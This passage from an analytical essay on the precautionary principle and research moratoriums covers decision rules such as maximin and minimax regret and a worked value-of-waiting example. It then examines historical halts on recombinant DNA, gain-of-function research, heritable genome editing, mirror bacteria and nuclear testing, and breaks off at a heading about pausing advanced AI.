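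Steel also examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that they had often led to no regulation, or only to mild measures such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that officials lean toward delay, but weaker evidence about research, because asbestos and saccharin were already on the market and had industries to defend them.

The strong version requires makers to show that their products are safe, which gives them a reason to run tests. Critics tend to miss this advantage. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for problems. The proof need not be absolute, though some critics suppose it must be. But someone has to decide how much proof is enough, and that becomes a practical problem when people want a halt to end.

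### Choosing by the worst case

Decision theorists have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule. The usual candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That choice is absurd if things are 99 percent likely to go well.

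In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he took from John Rawls's work on justice:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
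- Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance fits these conditions, and that the dispute over climate policy is really about whether climate change meets them. His version is more useful than Jonas's because opponents can see which condition they disagree about. It also covers less research than one might expect, because people often care a great deal about the gains. For example, a patient with an untreatable disease would not regard a treatment delayed by a halt as a small extra above an acceptable minimum.

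Other philosophers doubt that precaution reduces to one rule. *There is no core to precaution* argues that various practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports that philosophers increasingly advocate a principle only for catastrophes, while many still deny that a single principle could cover everything.

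An example by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how two cautious rules can conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, fail, or be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the chemical's harm to animals that drink there as a loss of 5, people could lose 17 by treating the lake but at most 12 by leaving it alone. By maximin, they should leave it alone.

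Another rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the one that would have been best in hindsight. Treating the lake needlessly or in vain is 5 worse than leaving it alone. Leaving it alone when the chemical would have saved it is 7 worse than treating it, so by this rule they should use the chemical. Advice to "be careful" does not settle which rule to use. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

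How long a halt should last also depends on why people focus on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons. People may be unable to assign sharp probabilities and so decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable, or they may think bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. If estimates of the chance of an accident range from one in a hundred to one in a million, someone with the first motive acts on one in a hundred, and research that narrows the range could persuade them to resume. It might not persuade someone with the second motive, who may find even a small, well-measured chance of disaster too high.

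### Risks that nobody recovers from

Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for his writing on rare events, defends a strict rule with Rupert Read and other colleagues in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). The rule applies to a small class of cases they call "ruin" problems, after the gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the game. They would forbid any action with a suspected risk of ruin for the public as a whole unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe.

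Part of their argument is that small risks add up when they are repeated. A gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look reasonable each time, but after 10,000 such gambles the chance of having been ruined is about 63 percent. This assumes the risk stays the same. If each gamble were half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance would never exceed 2 in 10,000. So the argument is strong against repeatedly accepting the same small risk, but much weaker against a field that becomes safer with practice.

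They also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, is still infinite, and no finite gain can outweigh it. Cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies gains and losses by their probabilities and compares the totals, no longer works. But halting may also carry some tiny chance of ruin, for example if the abandoned research would have stopped a pandemic. Both options would then have an infinite expected harm, and the calculation could not rank them.

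Taleb and colleagues reply that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years, so the chance that ordinary natural change ends everything is practically zero. That is a reasonable argument for leaving wild plants alone. It helps less in comparing a new technology with today's industrial society, which has a short record and some dangers of its own.

They are more persuasive about which cases deserve the strict rule. Harm must be able to spread through a whole system, and a single event must be able to outweigh all the others combined. Wealth meets the second condition, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, but body weight doesn't, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. They conclude that small-scale nuclear power calls for ordinary risk management, because its worst accidents are local and thoroughly studied. They apply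 the strict rule to genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and then can't be separated from them. Ellul, by contrast, wanted to end all nuclear research.

Their rule doesn't help much in designing a moratorium. Like Lagadec, they distrust a clean record, and they hold that a change to a whole system needs a very long record without harm before that record counts as evidence of safety. No such record can build up while the activity is forbidden, so a halt on these terms could hardly ever end. *The old-new meaning of the researcher's responsibility* (Grinbaum, 2015) contains a similar complaint about precaution in general. Without firm guidelines for when precaution must end, he writes, people are stuck between precaution and laissez-faire, neither of which they can justify.

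### What waiting is worth

Economists have an argument for temporary restraint that doesn't depend on pessimism. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits of preserving it were uncertain. If people clear a rainforest, they can't bring it back when they discover that it was valuable, but if they preserve it, they can still clear it later. Keeping that choice open is worth something if people may learn more in the meantime. Economists call this extra worth quasi-option value.

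In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD says the argument for delay requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It adds that costs can be irreversible as well as benefits, as when someone invests in equipment that has only one use. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. Greenhouse gases keep accumulating while governments put off cutting emissions, so in that case the chance to learn more is not by itself a reason to delay.

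An example shows how the three fit together. Suppose a project is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous is 8 percent, and the harm would be irreversible. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 92 − 80 = 12, which is better than the 0 from abandoning the project.

Now suppose people can halt the project and test it first. The halt costs 10. If the project is dangerous, the tests reveal this with probability *d*, and people abandon it. Otherwise they go ahead. The expected value of waiting is then:

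92 − 10 − 80 × (1 − *d*) = 2 + 80*d*

Waiting is better than going ahead when 2 + 80*d* is greater than 12, which means *d* must be above 12.5 percent. If the tests would catch half of all real dangers, waiting is worth 42. If they would catch none, it is worth 2, because the delay subtracts 10 and people then take the same gamble. In this example, a temporary halt is worthwhile only if people can learn something during it.

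How good the tests must be depends on how dangerous the project probably is:

| Chance of danger | Value of going ahead now | A halt is the best choice if tests catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | no level is enough |
| 2% | 78 | more than 50% of dangers |
| 8% | 12 | more than 12.5% |
| 20% | −120 | more than 65% |

At 1 percent the danger is too small to justify the delay, even if the tests are perfect. At 20 percent nobody should go ahead untested, so the choice is between a halt and abandoning the project, and a halt is better only if the tests are good enough for a favorable result to justify resuming. A moratorium therefore suits intermediate dangers best. When the danger is greater, people should give up the work unless they have very good tests.

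If the halt in the example costs 40 instead of 10, the tests must catch more than half of the dangers at the 8 percent level, and if it costs more than 80, no tests can justify it. If the halt still costs 10 but the tests wrongly condemn one safe project in ten, the share of dangers they must catch rises from 12.5 to 24 percent. If the possible harm is a thousand times greater, going ahead is sensible only after tests that catch all but about one danger in a thousand. The larger the possible harm, the more a moratorium resembles a ban, even if that harm is finite.

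The example also assumes that people can learn while the project is stopped. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption. In their model, information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This is plausible for a forest, which biologists can study while it stands, but less so for research, where the halted experiments may be the main source of information. A halt on research therefore works best if it stops the dangerous experiments but allows others that could help people understand the danger.

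### Learning early and learning late

A halt would often be easiest when people know least about what to look for. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they cannot know its harmful effects well enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

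In the worked example, both *d* and the cost of waiting rise as the technology matures. If an early halt costs 1, the tests need to catch only 1.25 percent of dangers to justify it. If a late halt costs 60, because businesses and their customers have come to rely on the work, the tests must catch 75 percent. An early halt can therefore make sense even if the tests are poor, and waiting for good tests can make a halt too expensive. The dilemma is worst when the cost of stopping rises faster than people's ability to find the danger.

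This reasoning is much less encouraging for unknown risks. Researchers test for harms that somebody has named and find others only by luck, as they did with the first evidence against DDT. Suppose that, of the 8 percent chance of danger, 5 points come from harms that people can name and 3 from harms that nobody has thought of. If the tests catch 60 percent of the named dangers and none of the others, *d* is 37.5 percent and the halt is well worthwhile. If people can name only 1 point of the 8, *d* falls to 7.5 percent and it is better to go ahead. When a halt is worthwhile, it is because of the dangers that people can name, and the unknown ones remain when it ends.

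Longer tests help only somewhat, since some harms appear only after wide use. Containment does better because it doesn't depend on prediction. A halt that gives people time to build a good barrier can therefore be worth more than the example suggests, since they can then go ahead safely instead of abandoning the project. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and wanted people to prefer technologies whose mistakes would show up quickly and cost little to correct. This advice is sensible for choosing between two designs, but less useful when the only available design could not be reversed.

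### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection is to strong precaution, which he defines as a demand for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation would be expensive. Every option carries some such risk. A halt to vaccine research might let people die of a disease that the vaccine would have prevented, so anyone who followed the rule strictly would have to forbid both the research and the halt.

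Defenders reply that hardly anybody proposes that rule. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom evenly balanced. Steel's version includes a consistency test, which rules out any precaution that the same version of the principle would also condemn. Taleb and colleagues answer the common objection that people take risks whenever they cross the road. They argue that a pedestrian's mistake kills one person and doesn't spread, while their rule concerns harms that can reach everyone.

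These replies support a limited version of the principle, but Sunstein is right that a halt also has victims. Taleb and colleagues handle this badly when they discuss hunger, calling the argument that people may starve without modified crops a "deceitful strategy" and comparing it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette. Their better point is that other remedies exist, such as adding vitamins to food instead of growing a modified rice that contains a precursor of vitamin A. If there is another way to get most of the benefit, a halt does little harm. If there isn't, people have to compare the harm from halting with the harm from continuing, and when both could be catastrophic, the principle is no longer enough to decide. Opponents of an AI pause likewise argue that people would die because of the delay.

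The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm object that anyone who always gives evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety will come to hold false beliefs, which could hold back science and do more harm than good. The usual reply is that scientists want the truth and guard against reporting effects that don't exist, while a regulator may reasonably prefer restricting a harmless chemical to approving a poisonous one. Toxicologists, for example, commonly set a limit for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerate by 100. They can do this without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive.

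This reply works better for chemicals than for moratoriums on research. A regulator who restricts a chemical can still let laboratories study it, and can correct the restriction if it was a mistake. If the restriction covers the study itself, researchers may never produce the evidence that the fear was exaggerated. Harris and Holm's criticism is therefore a good reason to keep a research halt narrow and to exempt work that tests whether the danger is real.

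A more common worry is that anyone could block any project by imagining a catastrophe. Philosophers who defend precaution generally answer that the threat must be plausible. Jeroen Hopster lists several names for this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes. David Resnik, another philosopher, asks for scientific arguments that the threat is plausible, such as a close precedent or agreement with what is already known. The threat need not be likely. By this standard, Berg and colleagues had a good case in 1974 because they could explain how the harm might happen.

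But this requirement also shuts out unknown risks, because people can't offer a precedent for a harm they haven't thought of or explain how it would happen. Grinbaum notes that rules based on worst cases have a related limit, since people still have to foresee the worst case. A halt based on unknown risks therefore needs a different kind of evidence. Taleb and colleagues suggest that scientists can often establish whether harm could spread through a system without knowing what the harm would be.

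Chlorofluorocarbons show how this might work. Manufacturers valued them because they hardly react with anything. Even without knowing about the ozone layer, people could have seen that such a gas might last a long time in the air and spread around the world. That would have been a fair reason to limit their release while chemists found out where they went, but not to ban them, since a harmless gas can last just as long.

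## What happened when lines of research were halted?

When biologists first worried about recombinant DNA, they could explain how harm might spread, but nobody had seen it happen. They voluntarily paused some experiments, and people who propose moratoriums still cite that decision.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course on Long Island, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to try to talk him out of it. As Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz told him she would not go on. Berg then dropped the experiment too, because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

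This private decision did little to prevent the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a simple way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with them to copy frog genes. Other laboratories began asking for the plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg said he was "really shocked". His own restraint had left others free to do the dangerous work, so when his committee met in April 1974 it decided to ask everybody to hold off.

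The moratorium lasted seven months, from the publication of the letter on 26 July 1974 to the end of a conference at Asilomar, California, on 27 February 1975. Many scientists protested, but none is known to have broken it. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, found no violation during the voluntary phase.

The letter had allowed work to resume once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate containment. The 150 scientists at Asilomar had made little progress in evaluating the hazards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) calls them extremely difficult to evaluate, even for the limited research already under way. Most participants voted to resume because they thought they could provide adequate containment.

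Their plan matched the strength of the containment to the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, a laboratory needed little more than white coats and a rule against eating at the bench. At the next level, researchers also had to stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. The most dangerous permitted work required airlocks, showers at the exit and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. The participants also realised that they could breed bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside a laboratory, which might make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. The plan still ruled out some experiments, including any that copied toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and any that grew more than ten litres of bacteria making a harmful product.

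The organisers kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda, and critics have since faulted them for it. On the day the meeting ended, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American work in the field, adopted the conference's draft statement on laboratory safety as interim rules.

The NIH took another sixteen months to issue permanent guidelines. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, released them on 23 June 1976 without waiting for the environmental impact statement that the law seemed to require. He explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists" and that several towns were threatening to restrict or forbid the research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted it for a time. Voluntary restraint had worked for seven months, but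 Fredrickson did not think it would last much longer than two years.

The guidelines were much more detailed than the Asilomar statement. For some experiments, researchers had to use strains of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For others, they also had to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals. At first the rules bound only scientists with NIH money, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that the other federal agencies adopted them and that most companies chose to comply. Congress considered a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, including one for a total moratorium pending a risk assessment, but passed none.

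Compliance was good but no longer perfect. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), copied the gene for rat insulin using a plasmid that the advisory committee had approved but Fredrickson had not yet certified. Ullrich seems to have misunderstood the difference between approval and certification. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically worse and less safe. The laboratory announced its success in May without mentioning the breach, and a reporter for *Science* exposed it that September.

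In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to send the report on his conduct to anyone reviewing his applications for related research or for NIH money.

### What the risk experiments found

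Fredrickson thought the 1976 guidelines needed revision within six months. The biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough specialists in infectious disease, who could have told them how unlikely the laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was to become an epidemic germ. The strain is weak and does badly in the human gut. But the guidelines had no procedure for revision, and they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while lawyers, environmental groups and members of Congress argued.

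The rules also hindered tests of whether they were necessary. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH planned to test the danger directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into laboratory *E. coli* and seeing whether the bacteria made mice ill. They had to work under the strictest containment, and opponents sued to stop the experiment. The government won the case in March 1978.

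Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published the results in 1979. Mice did not become infected when they ate the bacteria or were injected with them. Some purified viral DNA infected mice when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself. Critics replied, correctly, that a test with one virus in mice did not cover every risk. But it did answer the original fear, that viral genes in gut bacteria would become a new route of infection.

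The NIH then quickly relaxed its guidelines. A revised version took effect on 2 January 1979. A year later the NIH lowered the containment required for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain altogether. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

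LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who later chaired the committee's work on gene therapy, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set the research back by two or three years at most. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of such research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ. This is good evidence that the danger was small, but very weak evidence that the moratorium prevented a disaster, because by the time the work was widespread most of it was under light rules or none.

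The 1974 decision to pause some recombinant DNA research still looks reasonable, because nobody could then estimate the risks with confidence and a seven-month delay did little harm. The greater burden came after the pause, when detailed rules written with little knowledge of the risks proved much harder to change than the voluntary request had been.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

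Berg's committee had relied on persuasion, but American officials withheld funding to stop some "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a microbe new abilities. Flu researchers had already tried a voluntary halt. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, they and other flu scientists suspended such work for what was meant to be 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

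In the summer of 2014 the US government had a series of accidents in its laboratories. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for any project that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air among mammals. Researchers could still test natural strains unless they expected the tests to have either effect. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

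The pause stopped 21 projects. The NIH later let ten of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS, which suggests that the first definition covered much work that officials had not meant to stop.

The findings made during the pause came from desk studies. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, spent about a year on an analysis that ran to more than a thousand pages, and in May 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small share of the research was risky enough to need extra oversight. Nobody could test the risk of these viruses by experiment, as Rowe and Martin did for recombinant DNA, because ferrets are a rough guide to people and a direct test of whether an altered flu virus would cause a pandemic is out of the question.

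The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. The Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with a review, known as P3CO, of any proposal likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic germ. Reviewers approved flu projects in the two laboratories whose work had started the argument, and did not publish their reasoning. They saw only a few projects in the first five years, because the funding agencies decided which ones to send.

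The pause's limits were hard to enforce even among grant-holders. In 2016 the NIH questioned whether the pause covered work on bat coronaviruses that the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It decided that the work was not covered, provided that the researchers stopped and reported if a combined virus grew much faster than its parent. In 2021 the agency told Congress that one such virus had made mice sicker than the original did, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. The NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

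President Trump began another halt on 5 May 2025, when he signed an executive order telling agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asking for a new policy within 120 days. The policy, dated 20 July 2026, came more than ten months late. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the main change is that the rules now apply to any biological agent if the research could produce certain dangerous results, whereas older rules worked mostly from lists of germs. Borderline projects can still get money after review by an independent body. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

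Unlike the 2014 pause, the new policy is a funding ban with no planned end. It covers seven kinds of work, including making a germ more transmissible, helping it evade the immune system, and reviving extinct germs such as the 1918 flu virus.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report in Chinese, says that the 40 projects stopped in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the halted work is on antibodies and does not directly involve germs. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, said the new policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

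These complaints are more serious than the usual ones about red tape. Berg's committee named two types of experiment, and biologists could easily tell whether theirs was included. If scientists can't tell whether a rule covers their work, the cautious ones will drop safe projects and the bold ones will go ahead without knowing whether they are allowed to. The ban also has the same gap as the 2014 pause, because it covers only federally funded research. The administration wants to control privately funded research as well, but that would require a law from Congress.

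### Editing genes that children inherit

Restrictions on changing the genes of human sperm, eggs and embryos came long before anyone could do it well. In the 1980s the NIH committee that oversaw recombinant DNA announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals to alter inherited genes. Cook-Deegan praises this wording because it let the committee change its mind without a new law. Germany made such alterations a crime. There was little for either rule to prevent until about 2012, when CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA, made them practical.

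*Trust in Science* (2017) points out that the debate over CRISPR followed the pattern of the 1970s, with informal talks among colleagues, then a published appeal, then a large conference. The organisers of the conference, held in Washington in December 2015, said it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. They let laboratory research continue and did not call for a moratorium.

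In November 2018, just before the second international summit on human genome editing in Hong Kong, the public learned that He Jiankui had created gene-edited twins. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, but there were much safer ways to prevent infection. In December 2019, a Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. By then a third edited child had been born. The pregnancies had stayed secret from the public, although several scientists abroad knew something of his plans.

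The 2019 call in *Nature* for a fixed-term moratorium was a response to this failure. Paul Berg was among its 18 signatories, 45 years after his first such call. They counted about 30 countries whose laws already barred the use of heritable editing directly or indirectly. Governments did not adopt the international framework the signatories proposed. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two allied organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium. Companies were by then showing interest, and later that year the start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

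The exemption for laboratory work allowed researchers to discover a danger of embryo editing. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported that cutting a gene in human embryos often made them lose much or all of the chromosome carrying it. Nobody intended to implant these embryos, so a halt on the whole field would have left the danger unknown without protecting any more children.

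He Jiankui's conviction shows that China could punish a breach once it was public, but he was convicted only after three gene-edited children had been born. The halt has otherwise held for eleven years. No other case is publicly known, and a Russian scientist who announced plans in 2019 to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness did not carry them out.

### An organism nobody has made

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for a halt to work on creating mirror-image bacteria, which nobody could yet make. The molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each, such as left-handed building blocks in proteins and right-handed ones in DNA. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a bacterium made entirely of them might be possible in ten years or more.

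The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium would be very hard to stop. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might evade most of these defences, infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water, with no way to remove it. The scientists asked that nobody create one, even with built-in safeguards, and that funders not support attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that the danger was not real. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

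The halt on mirror bacteria is the clearest case so far of people acting while a technology is still easy to control, the early stage in the Collingridge dilemma. Very little is lost, because no laboratory has to shut anything down and no patient is waiting for a treatment that depends on a mirror bacterium. Drug companies are interested in mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, and the proposal would not restrict that work. Scientists can also test part of the danger without making the organism, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins.

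In 2025 researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The first sign of official action in government rules was the American policy of July 2026. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes a footnote that extends the policy's funding ban to creating mirror organisms. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against the work and that scientists disagreed about a ban.

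### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The most important moratorium to collapse was one between governments. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, carried out as many tests as they could before the deadline. The Soviet Union held two more in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped testing.

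There was no treaty and no inspection. Experts from both sides had agreed that summer that a network of monitoring posts could detect explosions as small as about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American data from underground tests that autumn then suggested that detection would be harder, and the negotiators in Geneva spent much of the next three years arguing about how many inspections each country would have to accept.

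Nobody found evidence of a secret Soviet test. But American scientists at Los Alamos carried out a few dozen "hydronuclear" experiments in 1960 and 1961, which released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of ordinary explosive. The government decided that these did not count as tests and kept them secret. Even a fairly simple moratorium therefore depended on who defined the forbidden activity.

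The commitment not to test weakened long before testing resumed. On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which wrecked the political relations the talks relied on. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it did so on 1 September. Within two months it had exploded dozens of bombs, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

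The Soviet test series was so large that preparations must have been under way for months while the moratorium still held. The United States, which had prepared less, resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviet tests began but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union gained an advantage by preparing to break the moratorium, which had lasted 34 months. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again accept a moratorium without inspections.

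### Why some halts held

The cases differ in who could have broken the halt, what they stood to gain, and whether anyone would have noticed.

| Halt | Length | Who could have broken it | What they stood to gain | Would others notice? | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | A small group of laboratories | Priority and prizes, later money | Probably, since results are worthless unpublished | None |
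| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | 38 months | Grant-holders, and anyone with other money | Mostly scientific credit | Yes for grants, otherwise doubtful | One disputed case |
| Heritable genome editing | 11 years so far | Many fertility clinics and laboratories | Fame, and lately profit | Often not before a birth | He Jiankui, three children |
| Mirror bacteria | 2 years so far | Nobody yet | Little | Unclear | None |
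| Nuclear tests | 34 months | Three governments, and France outside it | Military advantage | Yes in the air, not always underground | Open Soviet resumption |

The small size of the field helped the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA research. Berg's committee could reach nearly every relevant researcher through a few journals and telephone calls, and researchers who knew one another had reputations to lose. But the halt on nuclear testing failed with only three members, so a small group is not enough when each member fears what the others will gain.

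Having a single main funder also helped. Scientists knew that breaking the NIH guidelines could cost them their grants, and Cline's punishment made the threat credible. Control over funding works poorly when researchers can find other money. In 1974 Congress halted most federally funded research on living fetuses around the time of abortion until a commission had reported. The commission recommended an ethics board to review difficult cases, including in vitro fertilisation. Officials let that board lapse in 1980 but still required its approval, so no such project could get federal money. Cook-Deegan reports that research on fertilisation moved to private clinics, and that a congressional agency concluded in 1988 that the government had thrown away its main means of influencing it.

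The basic method had little commercial value in 1974, but its value was rising quickly. Yi found that Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two men who had signed the letter. Berg worried that news of the application would disrupt the safety talks. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and the breach at UCSF a year later happened during a race to copy the insulin gene. The same halt would probably have met far more resistance if it had begun three years later, as Salomon's argument for early rules implies.

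It also matters whether people can easily test the danger. The polyoma experiment let the NIH drop rules that scientists were starting to resent, and rules lose authority once the reasons for them are gone. Cook-Deegan thinks that more burdensome or scientifically doubtful guidelines would have led to more breaches. Researchers, he writes, could "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" but would not accept permanent limits. Nobody has found an equally easy test for engineered flu viruses, which is one reason the argument over them has gone on since 2012.

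The halt on heritable genome editing has held better than one would expect, given that many clinics could do it and breaches would be hard to detect. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead, so few need editing. Many countries also ban it, and most doctors find it repellent for now. If editing became safe, or if parents wanted it for other reasons, the halt would depend much more on enforcement.

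### Do the successes prove much?

Sceptics can argue, with some justification, that Asilomar is famous because it worked, and that people who draw lessons from it have picked a favourable example. In 1939 Leo Szilard and other physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear fission because they feared what Germany would do with it. A French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published, and the effort collapsed until American journals began holding papers back in 1940. Few advocates of moratoriums mention this episode, or the ethics board that officials let lapse.

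Compliance may also have been worse than the record shows, because violations are recorded only when somebody discovers them. A reporter brought the UCSF breach to light, and a patent trial in the 1990s uncovered facts that the official investigations had missed. The lack of known violations in 1974 is reassuring because the field was tiny and researchers gossiped. A lack of known violations in private clinics offering genome editing would be much weaker evidence of compliance.

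Experiments that people quietly abandon also leave few traces, and Mertz's is known mainly because it led to something famous. A count of public moratoriums therefore leaves out both breaches and private restraint, and nobody knows which is more common.

The other objection is that a halt only delays the work, as several of these did. Recombinant DNA research resumed within a year and became an industry. Funding resumed for the flu experiments that led to the 2014 pause. The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 were larger than any before, and the Soviet Union may have used the halt to prepare them. People who think the research should never happen have good reason to find this record discouraging.

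For someone who wants the work to happen safely, the value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Between 1974 and 1976 biologists designed bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, which they might not have done otherwise. The 38-month gain-of-function pause achieved little for its length. Officials produced a long analysis and a review process that few projects ever reached.

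A delay can also last long enough to matter. Scientists have been able to edit human embryos since 2015, but only three children are known to have been born from edited embryos. A free market in fertility treatment might have produced many more before anyone knew that editing could make embryos lose chromosomes. The nuclear moratorium collapsed, but two years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance.

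## Why do some people argue that advanced AI should be paused?

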